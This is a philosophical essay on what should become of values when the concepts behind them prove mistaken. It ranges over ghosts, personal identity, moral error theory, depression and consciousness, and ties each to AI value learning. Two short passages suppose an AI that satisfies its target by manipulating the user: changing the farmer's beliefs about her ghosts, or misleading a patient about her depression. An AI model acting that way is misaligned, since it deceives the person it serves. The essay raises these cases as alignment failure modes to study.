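Suppose the farmer, like the person in Demski's version of the ghost example, explains most of her morality by the need to keep her ancestors' ghosts happy. She says this is why she never lies, puts out grain for the dead, and forbids her daughter to marry into a family her grandfather hated. When she learns that there are no ghosts, she could respond in several ways.

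| Response | Honesty | Grain for the dead | The marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop whatever she explained by ghosts | She gives it up | She stops | She allows it |
| Keep her values on other grounds | She keeps it for the sake of the living | She continues it as a custom | She still forbids it |
| Reinterpret "pleasing the ghosts" as honouring the dead | She keeps it if her ancestors prized it | It becomes an act of remembrance | It depends on what her grandfather would have wanted |
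| Think through each value, with help | She probably keeps it | She has to decide | She probably allows it |

Dropping every value attached to the concept would discard too much. In Demski's description, someone who does this still enjoys pleasure, beauty and dancing, but no longer attaches much value to truth, life or family. Keeping every value would preserve the grudge as well as the honesty. An advantage of reinterpreting them is that her grandfather was a real person with real wishes, so claims about what he would have wanted can be true or false. But she wanted him to be content now, and remembering him doesn't make him content. She may regard remembrance as a new value rather than a translation of the old one.

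The fourth response requires her to separate what she would have come to value anyway from what her belief in ghosts distorted. A critic can reply that this is easier than it sounds, because most people's values never depended on believing in ghosts. A woman who loves her children, for example, will go on protecting them, whatever she used to say about her ancestors.

The reply is probably right about most people, but we can't tell which ones from how they explain their values. Suppose the farmer's utility is H + F + G, where H is her honesty, F is her family's welfare and G is the ghosts' contentment. If there are no ghosts, G is the same for every option, and H + F still ranks her options. But if her utility is only F + G, and she is honest because she thinks lies upset the ghosts, then without ghosts honesty has value only when it helps her family. She might say "I am honest for my ancestors'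 sake" in either case. We would learn more from whether she lies when she thinks the ghosts cannot know, or whether neighbours who stopped believing in ghosts also stopped being honest.

Demski accepts that alignment faces no special problem if a person's mind already determines how she would adjust and an AI can work this out. He then considers a harder case, in which she would not trust her own adjustment. She would eventually find something to believe and do, but she has no confidence now that it would be good. An AI could predict her first reaction perfectly and still not know what she should value. She would want to know how she would react if she were wiser and had thought about it carefully, and for this she needs philosophical help.

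Alignment researchers have proposed several ways to make "wiser" precise. One is to work out what people would think if they were smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together. Another is to have AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Both can help her notice considerations she would have missed. But they might lead her to different conclusions, and she would then have to decide which kind of reflection to trust.

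An assistant still has to act while she thinks. Suppose she asks it to plan next year's planting, and the family shrine stands in the best field. Ploughing up the shrine this year would bring extra grain worth 10 to her, but destroying it would be a loss of 50 if she would have decided on reflection to keep it. If the probability that she would keep it is p, the expected value of ploughing now is 10 − 50p, which is negative when p is above one fifth. In that case, the assistant should leave the shrine alone for a year, since she can still plough it up later.

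### Does concern for one's own future need a deep fact?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the self, which matters more to most people than ghosts do. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, observed that most of us seem to believe that any future person must be either us or someone else. That would be true if each person had an indivisible soul. Parfit argued that we have no such soul, and that a person's existence just consists in a brain, a body and a series of physical and mental events. This view is called *reductionism* about persons, and its opponents hold that identity involves some *further fact*. If Parfit was right, many people's concept of themselves contains a false claim, and it is unclear what should happen to their special concern for their own futures.

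His best-known case is an operation in which a surgeon transplants each half of a person's brain into a different body. Both people who wake up have the patient's memories and character. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* goes through the possible descriptions of this outcome. It would be odd to say the patient has died, since people can survive losing half their brain. It would be arbitrary to pick one of the two as the patient, and contradictory to say the patient is both, since they are two people.

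Parfit concluded that the question has no answer. If a chess club splits into a Tuesday club and a Wednesday club, somebody who knows where every member went knows everything that happened, and whether the old club "survived" depends only on how we use the word. He also thought the operation is about as good for the patient as ordinary survival. In his view, *relation R* is what matters, meaning the chain of memories, intentions and other psychological links between a person now and a person later, and the patient has this relation to both people.

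If a patient's utility function depends on whether she survives an operation, it assigns the operation no score, because it is neither true nor false that she survives. If she cares about relation R instead, the operation gets a good score. But *Can you be selfish without a self?* explains that relation R comes in degrees, so a person who cares about it might care less about herself at 80 than about herself next week.

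Mark Johnston, an influential critic of Parfit, thought we should go on caring about personal identity as we already do. He attributed to Parfit the principle that if one fact consists in others, only those other facts can matter. If everything consists in facts about particles, which don't matter in themselves, the principle implies that nothing matters. Johnston took this as proof that the principle is false. Personal identity can matter even if the facts it consists in don't, just as a painting can have a value that its paint and canvas lack.

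Parfit gave up the general principle but kept a narrower one for cases where the connection is purely conceptual. Someone who knows about a small group of trees on a hill learns nothing new about the world on hearing that the hill has a copse. Similarly, if an oracle had told a man everything about his future body and mind, he would learn no further fact from being told whether he would survive. The narrower principle does not cover particles, because someone could know everything about the particles in a person and still have a lot to learn about the person. Johnston replied that reductionism cannot be a conceptual truth if it depends on evidence, and Parfit had said that good evidence of reincarnation would have counted against reductionism.

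*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* judges that Johnston has the stronger case in this exchange. It proposes a more radical reductionism from Buddhist philosophy, which holds that persons and all other composite things are useful fictions. It argues that this version avoids Johnston's objections and keeps Parfit's conclusion that identity is not what matters.

Johnston's argument seems to show that a thing doesn't lose its value just because it consists of parts, which is also Arbital's view of warmth. But it doesn't show that concern should stay with identity. Parfit's judgement that the operation is about as good as survival doesn't depend on the principle Johnston refuted. Someone who shares that judgement has a reason to move her concern to relation R, while someone who finds the prospect of the operation as bad as death has no such reason. The two could agree about everything that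 happens to the brain, the bodies and the memories.

### What if no moral claim is true?

*Moral error theorists* believe that all moral judgements are false, because such judgements presuppose reasons that bind people regardless of what they want, and no such reasons exist. If they are right, the mistaken concept is morality itself. In *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, Lutz (2014) asks what people should do then, using "should" to mean only what would serve the goals they already have. In his example, Errol has just finished a dissertation defending error theory. His friend Rachel is watching a news report about a serial killer and asks him if he agrees that it's awful.

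*Abolitionists* would have Errol give up moral talk, as chemists gave up talk of phlogiston. Lutz doubts that people could do this, since moral habits go back to early childhood. If Errol did, he might lose a friend, and he would lose a check on actions he would later regret.

*Conservationists* advise someone who has concluded that his moral beliefs are false to keep them in daily life and to remember in seminars that they are false. Lutz objects that this means believing and disbelieving the same thing, which is irrational and perhaps impossible.

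*Fictionalists* recommend treating morality as a story and playing along, as a Sherlock Holmes fan might tour London looking for places from the stories. But a fan who knows Holmes is fictional wouldn't try to warn him about Moriarty. If Errol refrained from stealing because of a story, he would be acting as though it were true, and Lutz thinks he could do that only by deceiving himself.

Lutz's own proposal, *substitutionism*, is a form of rescue. He divides the claims people make about a thing into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. The claim that God gave Moses the Ten Commandments is negotiable, because an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator of the universe who never did so would still be God, but the claim that God is perfectly good is non-negotiable. Error theorists think one of morality's non-negotiable claims is false. Lutz recommends dropping that claim and using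 moral language for what remains, which he calls the *salvaged concept*. For example, Errol can tell Rachel that the killer is awful and mean that he strongly disapproves of the killer.

The drawback is that Rachel will take him to mean something else. Lutz compares this with a scavenger hunt for figures with four equal sides, in which Steve points to a rhombus and calls it a square because his partner doesn't know the word "rhombus". This causes no trouble because they both care only about the equal sides. The comparison works for Errol and Rachel if she mainly wants to know whether he shares her revulsion. It would not excuse an AI that told the farmer her ancestors were content and meant that her family still remembers them, because she cares about the part the AI left out.

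Jaquet (2020) argues in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* that views like Lutz's are really abolitionism. A belief about one's own disapproval, or about how much distress a crime causes, is not a moral judgement, and abolitionists can hold such beliefs too. If Jaquet is right, rescuing a value differs little in practice from dropping it and adopting something similar. Either way, the new attitude matters because of how it affects what people do.

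Each proposal is a recommendation for people with certain goals. *The Goal Problem in the “Now What” Problem* (2022) argues that goals specified in enough detail to support a proposal will probably be ones that normal people don't have. The default in favour of rescue may have the same weakness, since it relies on confused people finding rescue more attractive than the alternatives, and some may not.

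### When is it right to drop the value?

People abandon some mistaken concepts completely. Jaquet notes that atheists rarely still believe that God disapproves of homosexuality. But he thinks people should keep believing 1 + 1 = 2 even if all of arithmetic rested on a false assumption, because the consequences of stopping would be terrible.

Hostility to witches is a clear case of a value that should be dropped. Suppose villagers believe some of their neighbours kill cattle and sicken children with curses, and want these witches punished. Nobody has such powers, but if we looked for whatever best fits the role of "witch", we would still find someone, most likely the unpopular old women the villagers already accuse. It would be monstrous to transfer the hostility to these women, even though doing so would change the villagers' behaviour least.

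Rewinding gives a better result. The villagers hated witches because they feared for their children and their cattle. Those fears still make sense, and the villagers can now direct them at the diseases responsible. The hostility no longer has a purpose. The default in favour of rescue should in any case be weaker for values that call for harming someone, because mistakenly rescuing this hostility would get innocent people killed, while mistakenly rescuing warmth would waste some fuel.

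Arbital has a thought experiment that helps with such cases, which is to imagine what a person would have come to value if she had always known the truth. A child who grew up knowing that curses don't work would have no reason to hate her elderly neighbours over dead cattle, while one who knew that the dead feel nothing would probably still learn to be honest. But the test can discard too much. Someone raised without a belief in equal souls might never have arrived at equal rights, and few people would accept this as a reason to give those rights up.

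It therefore also helps to ask whether a person still endorses the value once she knows the truth and how she came to hold it. Most people who learn about the religious background of equal rights go on supporting them. One hopes that most villagers who learned what was killing their cattle would be ashamed of having hated their neighbours. If one of them went on hating the old women anyway, his hatred never depended on the belief in witches. Correcting his factual beliefs will not remove that hatred, and the objection to it is then a moral one.

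## What does a wrong diagnosis cost, and what of concepts that fit neither case?

In the early 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief. They feared that strong anaesthetics would kill such small patients, and many doctors believed that a newborn's crying and thrashing were reflexes that involved no pain. In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a trial of premature babies who needed heart surgery. All the babies had the usual light anaesthesia, and some also had fentanyl, an opioid. Those given fentanyl had much smaller hormonal stress responses and fewer complications afterwards.

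Doctors who dismissed newborn pain treated something real as if it did not exist, and so neglected something the babies' parents cared about a great deal. This kind of error can last a long time, because people have no reason to look for something they think does not exist.

The opposite error is to go on looking for something that isn't there. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet must be to explain the motion of Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. Mercury's orbit also drifted slightly from the predictions, so in 1859 he proposed that there was unseen matter close to the Sun. Astronomers searched there for decades for a planet they called Vulcan, and several thought they had seen it. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the drift without a new planet. The same reasoning had worked for Neptune, and when it failed for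 Mercury, astronomers wasted little more than some nights of observing and some eclipse expeditions.

The error can do more harm when someone has given the AI a goal that involves the missing thing. Suppose engineers assume that an AI lacks data on the farmer's ancestral ghosts, and tell it to keep the ghosts content in the meantime. The AI might settle on a stand-in such as wet soil, as de Blanc's method would. Or the engineers might train it on the farmer's reports of how content the ghosts seem. Since there are no ghosts to help, the AI could improve those reports only by changing what she believes.

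### A threshold for keeping a value

Which error to risk depends on how likely each is and how much harm it would do. Suppose, for illustration, that dropping a value whose object is real does 100 units of harm, and keeping a value whose object is not real does 5 units of harm through wasted effort.

| | The object is real | The object is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the value | 0 | 5 |
| Drop the value | 100 | 0 |

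If p is the probability that the object is real, dropping the value has an expected cost of 100p and keeping it has an expected cost of 5(1 − p). Keeping it is better when

100p > 5(1− p), or p > 5/105 ≈ 4.8%

At a probability of 20%, for example, dropping the value has an expected loss of 20 and keeping it has an expected loss of 4. A test that settled the matter would prevent the smaller loss, so it would be worth up to 4. With these losses, someone who is 90% sure that a concept is mistaken should still keep the value attached to it.

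The threshold is low only because of the sizes assigned to the two harms. If the harm of 5 recurs every year and the harm of 100 happens only once, keeping the value for 20 years does 100 in harm, and the threshold rises to one half. It is higher still for the villagers who wanted to punish witches. If witches are real, ignoring them might do 100 in harm through dead cattle and sick children. If they are not, keeping the hostility gets innocent women killed, which might be a harm of 1,000. The threshold is then 1,000/1,100, or about 91%.

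The calculation works for witches once someone has put a number on the harm of each kind of mistake, but people with different values will choose different numbers. A villager who already despises the accused women may rate the harm of punishing them wrongly at 5. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that witches exist, he is above his threshold of 4.8% and will go on hunting them. A neighbour who also thinks the chance is 10%, but rates that harm at 1,000, is far below her threshold. The villager's arithmetic is correct, and more evidence about curses would stop him only if it lowered his estimate below 4.8%.

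People can also exaggerate the stakes. If a priest claims that an angry ghost would do a million units of harm, a five-in-a-million chance that he is right is enough to justify continuing the offerings. An AI that accepted such claims would protect any value whose defender claimed a large enough loss. It has to judge how believable the claimed loss is, and the formula doesn't show how.

### Is depression one thing?

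The calculation also assumes that the object of a value is either real or not. Depression doesn't fit this assumption well, though few people doubt that the suffering is real. Demski used depression as an example of a latent variable that might be either a summary of several linked problems or a further fact behind them, and psychologists disagree about which it is.

In *A network theory of mental disorders*, Borsboom (2017) contrasts these disorders with lung cancer. A patient with a lung tumour may cough up blood, feel chest pain and be short of breath. The tumour causes all three symptoms, so they fade if treatment removes it. For most mental disorders, researchers have found no such common cause. Borsboom argues that none exists, because the symptoms cause one another. Poor sleep makes people tired, for instance, and losing interest in things can make them feel guilty.

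If these links are strong enough, the symptoms can continue after whatever set them off has gone. Suppose, in a toy model, that there are five symptoms, and each is active today if outside stress plus the number of other symptoms active yesterday comes to at least 3. A bereavement that adds 3 units of stress switches on all five. When the stress has passed, each symptom still has four others active, so all five stay on. If the links were half as strong, those four would contribute only 2 and the symptoms would switch off. Borsboom suggests that normal grief works like the case with weaker links. It can look exactly like depression at the time, but it passes because the symptoms don't keep one another going.

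The toy model also shows that treatment would have to relieve at least two symptoms at once to end the illness. If it relieves only one, the other four still have three active neighbours each, so they persist, and the treated symptom comes back when treatment stops. If it relieves two, the other three have only two active neighbours each, so they switch off and nothing is left to restart them. If a hidden cause were producing all five symptoms, relieving any two would not end the illness while that cause remained.

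Researchers could therefore tell the two accounts apart by changing particular symptoms. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) also recommends changing the connections between symptoms, and measuring people often enough to follow how the symptoms develop. Researchers would directly refute the network account if they identified depression's latent variable with an independently measurable state, such as a shortage of serotonin in the brain. *Network Psychometrics* reported no sign of such a discovery.

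Most of the available evidence is less direct. It comes from *factor analysis*, which estimates how many underlying variables are needed to explain why people's answers to different questions correlate. *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement* (Fried, Flake and Robinaugh, 2022) reports that studies of three of the best-known depression scales have found between one and seven factors. The scales also disagree about what depression includes. Seven common scales cover 52 symptoms in total, 40% of which appear on only one scale. Among 3,703 patients diagnosed with depression, researchers counted more than 1,000 combinations of symptoms. A diagnosis requires five of nine criteria, so any two patients must share at least one. But the sleep criterion covers both sleeping too little and sleeping too much, so two patients who share only that criterion can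 have no symptoms in common.

A scale may even measure different things before and after treatment. *Measuring depression over time . . . Or not?* (2016) examined four scales in two studies with a total of 3,509 participants. Each scale needed at least three factors, and the pattern of factors changed over time, usually becoming simpler as people's depression eased. A fall from 20 points to 10 may therefore not be a fall in any single quantity. The score may just be a sum of different parts, as total cholesterol is.

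Other studies support a single variable. *Internal structure and factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire −9 (PHQ-9)* found that one factor was essentially enough to explain nearly 6,000 Argentineans' answers to a nine-question scale, and that the scale worked the same way for men and women and across age groups. Among university students in Bogotá, *Psychometric Validity of the CES‐D Scale for Assessing Depressive Symptoms* attributed over 70% of the questions' shared variance to a general factor, although questions about positive feelings fitted it poorly. Differences in who was studied may explain part of the disagreement, since Fried and colleagues note that answers are usually more consistent with one another in the general population than among patients.

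Genetic studies also find that the symptoms of depression overlap heavily but not completely. *Dissecting depression* (Yang, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) combined data on nine symptoms from more than 750,000 people and needed three factors to describe the genetic influences on them. *Symptom-specific genetics reveal heterogeneity within major depressive disorder* (Goula, Huider and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, found two factors with a correlation of 0.85, so they share about 72% of their variance. The factor that includes insomnia, guilt and suicidality had more genetic overlap with schizophrenia and autism, while the factor that includes low mood, fatigue and weight gain overlapped with heart disease and metabolic problems. Someone who only wanted to predict who will become depressed might lose little by merging the two factors, but someone trying to prevent heart disease would want to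 keep them separate.

Even a perfect one-factor result would not show that depression has a single cause. Symptoms that strongly reinforce one another also rise and fall together, so factor analysis will tend to find one factor for them too. A result with several factors doesn't establish the network theory either, since there could be several hidden causes. *Don't blame the model* (2018) argues that common-cause models are not inherently flawed and that the usual reasons for replacing them with networks are misguided. *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026) found that the evidence for particular links is thin in a large share of published networks. In *Mental Health Professionals' Attitudes Towards the Network Theory of Mental Disorders*, most clinicians agreed that symptoms form networks and that treatment changes how they interact, but they disagreed about what causes disorders.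 Some commented that the theory ignores the underlying biology.

Probably no single hidden cause produces everything doctors call depression, but it would be absurd to stop caring about depression for that reason. A patient who wants to stop being depressed mostly wants to sleep, to enjoy things again and to stop wishing she were dead. Her symptoms are real, whatever connects them. If she also wants to be free of the condition that keeps bringing them back, the network theory can describe that condition too, since Borsboom defines a mental disorder as the state in which a strongly connected network of symptoms has become stuck.

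An assistant that aimed to reduce her score on a scale could still go wrong. One treatment might lower the score six points by improving her sleep and appetite, and another might lower it just as much by relieving guilt and thoughts of suicide. She would probably not think the two treatments equally good. The assistant should ask her which symptoms matter most, and consider how they affect one another when it chooses a treatment.

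Fried and colleagues compare measuring depression today to measuring temperature in the seventeenth century, when instrument makers kept their own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another". People used imperfect thermometers to improve their understanding of temperature, and used that understanding to improve the thermometers. The comparison is encouraging, but physicists began this process with a single concept of heat and ended up with temperature, energy and entropy.

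### Trusting a model that knows more

Patients can't wait for psychologists to settle these questions. Demski proposes that an AI should pursue people's values according to models that, by those people's own standards, track what they care about well. The AI can understand depression differently from the patient, as long as she has good reason to believe that its estimates of how depressed she is are accurate.

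He asks the reader to imagine a psychiatrist with a degree in philosophy and a doctorate in research psychology, who has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better drugs and therapies. A patient might well trust this psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed she is over her own, even if the theory contained no single variable called depression. Having a concept does not commit her to thinking that her own way of applying it is best.

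According to Demski, the AI's estimates have to match the patient's actual condition, as she would understand it if she knew more. If engineers trained the AI to agree with her own estimate, it could succeed by misleading her. She can use other evidence to judge whether its estimates match her condition, including how its designers built it and whether it seems to be trying to fool her.

The proposal works well for depression, because the patient can learn that her symptoms reinforce one another and still recognise what the AI is tracking. It also works for an omitted variable, since people would have no reason to trust an estimate of loneliness based only on telephone records. It is less safe for an empty concept. The farmer may believe that a medium tracks her ancestors' contentment better than she can, and an AI could earn the same trust by talking as the medium does. Only her belief that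 the estimate follows the truth is then left of Demski's condition, because there is no truth for it to follow. The AI would have to tell her that there are no ghosts, and help her think about what she wants once she knows.

Demski also mentions a way to avoid the problem. People might approve of an AI's *policy*, its general way of acting, because they expect good results, without agreeing on which of their variables it tracks. A patient could likewise approve of how a doctor works without having an opinion about what depression is. But she would still need to judge the results, presumably using the same imperfect concepts.

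### Is consciousness like life?

People broadly agree on the phenomena of depression and argue about what connects them, but they disagree about whether the central phenomenon of consciousness exists at all. An AI with a complete model of how a human brain works could predict that a man with toothache will groan, hold his jaw and say that it hurts, without having a variable for what the pain feels like to him. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model would leave anything out.

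In 1995, David Chalmers separated the "easy" problems of consciousness, such as how the brain discriminates between colours or controls attention, from the "hard" problem of why this activity comes with experience. He argued that someone could explain every function without explaining why being in pain feels like anything. He suggested treating experience as a basic feature of the world, like mass or charge, with laws connecting it to physical processes. On this view, the felt quality of pain is an omitted variable that a richer model would contain.

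Dennett replied in 1996 with the comparison to vital force. He imagined a vitalist telling molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair were the easy problems of life, and that the really hard problem was life itself. Biologists solved the "easy" problems, and no further problem of life was left. Dennett expected that once scientists had explained all the functions, no further problem of consciousness would be left either.

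Chalmers had already answered a version of this comparison. Vitalists, he argued, doubted that any physical mechanism could do what living things do. They agreed the task was to explain functions, so their doubts ended when biologists found the mechanisms. Driesch proposed entelechy to explain how an embryo develops, but consciousness is itself what people want explained, not something they proposed to explain behaviour.

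Chalmers is right about this difference, so the history of vitalism can't settle the question by itself. But people may still misdescribe the thing that needs explaining. If the farmer dreams that her grandmother speaks to her, the dream needs an explanation, but she may be wrong to describe it as a visit. Consciousness might likewise need an explanation even if it isn't what it seems to be.

Keith Frankish developed this idea in 2016 under the name *illusionism*. He accepts that people see, feel and suffer, in the sense of being in states that guide what they do and say, but denies that these states have *phenomenal* properties, the private, indescribable feels that people seem to find when they attend to their own experience. On his account, introspection misrepresents complicated physical states as having these simple qualities. This replaces the hard problem with the *illusion problem*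 of explaining why people are so strongly inclined to believe in phenomenal properties.

Critics object that an illusion of pain would itself hurt, because if it seems to a man that he is in agony, he surely is in agony. Frankish replies that this assumes what is in dispute. For an illusionist, "it seems to him that he is in agony" means that his brain represents him as being in a certain kind of state, and a representation need not have the property it represents, just as a picture of a red apple can be in black and white.

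Chalmers put the objection more bluntly in 2018, arguing that illusionism is false because it implies that nobody feels pain, and people sometimes do. Illusionists can answer that "pain" is ambiguous. On their view, people do have states that they hate and try to escape, but those states lack the phenomenal property that philosophers add. Whether this answer is enough depends on whether one thinks the property is an addition, and many people find it the most obvious thing about pain.

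Chalmers also gave what he regards as a stronger argument for illusionism. Suppose scientists can explain why people believe they have phenomenal properties without mentioning those properties. People would then hold the belief whether or not it was true, which seems to make it unreliable. A believer can reply that she knows her pain directly rather than by inference, or that the brain processes in the explanation might themselves make her conscious. Neither side has found an argument that the other must accept. In a 2020 survey, about 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem, and about 30% did not. Fewer than 5% favoured eliminating consciousness altogether.

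The tests that distinguish loneliness from ghosts are of little use for phenomenal properties. Someone who thinks these properties exist may agree that an AI with a complete model of the brain could predict all behaviour without them. In that case, adding a person's judgements about her experience to the AI's data would not improve its predictions, whether or not the properties exist.

Much of what people value seems to depend on the answer. François Kammerer raised this in 2019 as the *normative challenge* to illusionism. Agony seems to be bad because of how it feels. Illusionists who accept this may have to conclude that nothing is bad in that way, while those who reject it have to explain what does make agony bad. They might say that it is bad because the sufferer desperately wants it to stop. This preserves the claim that agony is bad, but some people will feel that it leaves out the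 main reason for caring.

Someone who is 90% convinced by illusionism, and who thinks illusionism makes suffering unimportant, still leaves a 10% chance that suffering matters a great deal. That is about twice the illustrative threshold of 4.8%, so she should go on treating other people's pain as bad. She would probably do so anyway, since illusionists don't generally recommend indifference to pain.

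The opposing views also lead to much the same action in familiar cases. Chalmers believes that any two systems organised the same way in fine enough detail have the same experiences. If so, some function of the AI's variables rises and falls with the man's pain, and an assistant could use it to decide when he needs a dentist. An illusionist would want the assistant to track much the same brain states, because those are the states he can't stand.

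The difference matters more for creatures that share only some of these states. Suppose an animal avoids injury and learns from it but shows no sign of dwelling on it. If Chalmers is right, there is a fact about whether the animal feels anything, and people should want to find out. If Dennett's comparison is right, the question may be like asking whether a virus is alive. People could then know everything about the animal and still have to decide how much its state matters. The harm from wrongly keeping a value may also be greater here than 5, if protecting the animal deprives people of something they badly need.

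### How many claims may fail?

These cases support a general objection to the distinction between mistaken concepts and omitted variables. Hardly anything fits every claim people make about it, so the distinction depends on how many claims may fail and which ones count as defining. Depression, for example, counts as a mistaken concept under a strict standard because it has no single cause, but as a sound concept under a relaxed one.

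The objection is correct about the line, but the two cases still differ because a better model affects them differently. A concept's *fit* in a model is the share of its defining claims that are true when we replace the concept with the best available function of the model's variables, giving more weight to claims that matter more to the person. The figures below are made up to show the pattern.

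| Concept | Best fit in the AI's present model | Best fit in any accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, with only telephone records | 30% | 95% |
| Caloric, in modern physics | 70% | 70% |
| The ghosts' contentment | 10% | 10% |

Both columns are matters of degree, and someone could dispute whether 70% is enough to call a concept sound. But a richer model raises the figure for loneliness by 65 points and doesn't raise it for the other two concepts. An engineer can act on the figures without setting a threshold for soundness. A large gap between the columns is a reason to collect more data, and a low figure in the last column is a reason to ask the person which of her claims she would give up.

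The last column is always an estimate, because nobody can examine every accurate model. A single fact can limit the estimate, as the failed harvest did for the ghosts. For consciousness, the estimate is disputed. Frankish argued in 2012 that there is no stable middle position in which experience has a felt quality but lacks the stronger features philosophers have attributed to it, such as being private and beyond description. He thinks that once people give up those features, they are left only with the brain's tendency to judge that there is a felt quality. Someone who disagrees will think the concept can lose several of its traditional claims and still fit something real very well.

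Fit can also replace probability in the threshold calculation if a value weakens in proportion to its concept's failure. Suppose a concept has a known fit of 70%. Dropping the value then loses 0.7 × 100 = 70, and keeping it wastes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Both figures change only slightly when fit changes slightly, so there is no need to protect a value fully at 71% and ignore it at 69%. Unlike in the probability case, no test is worth running, because the facts are already known.

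However, values don't always weaken in proportion to how many of the beliefs behind them are false. Suppose the farmer and her sister both learn that the dead feel nothing, but that everything else they believed about their grandmother is true. The farmer wanted her grandmother to be happy now, so the one false belief was the only one that mattered. Her sister mainly wanted to do what their grandmother would have asked, so she can go on tending the shrine for the same reason as before.
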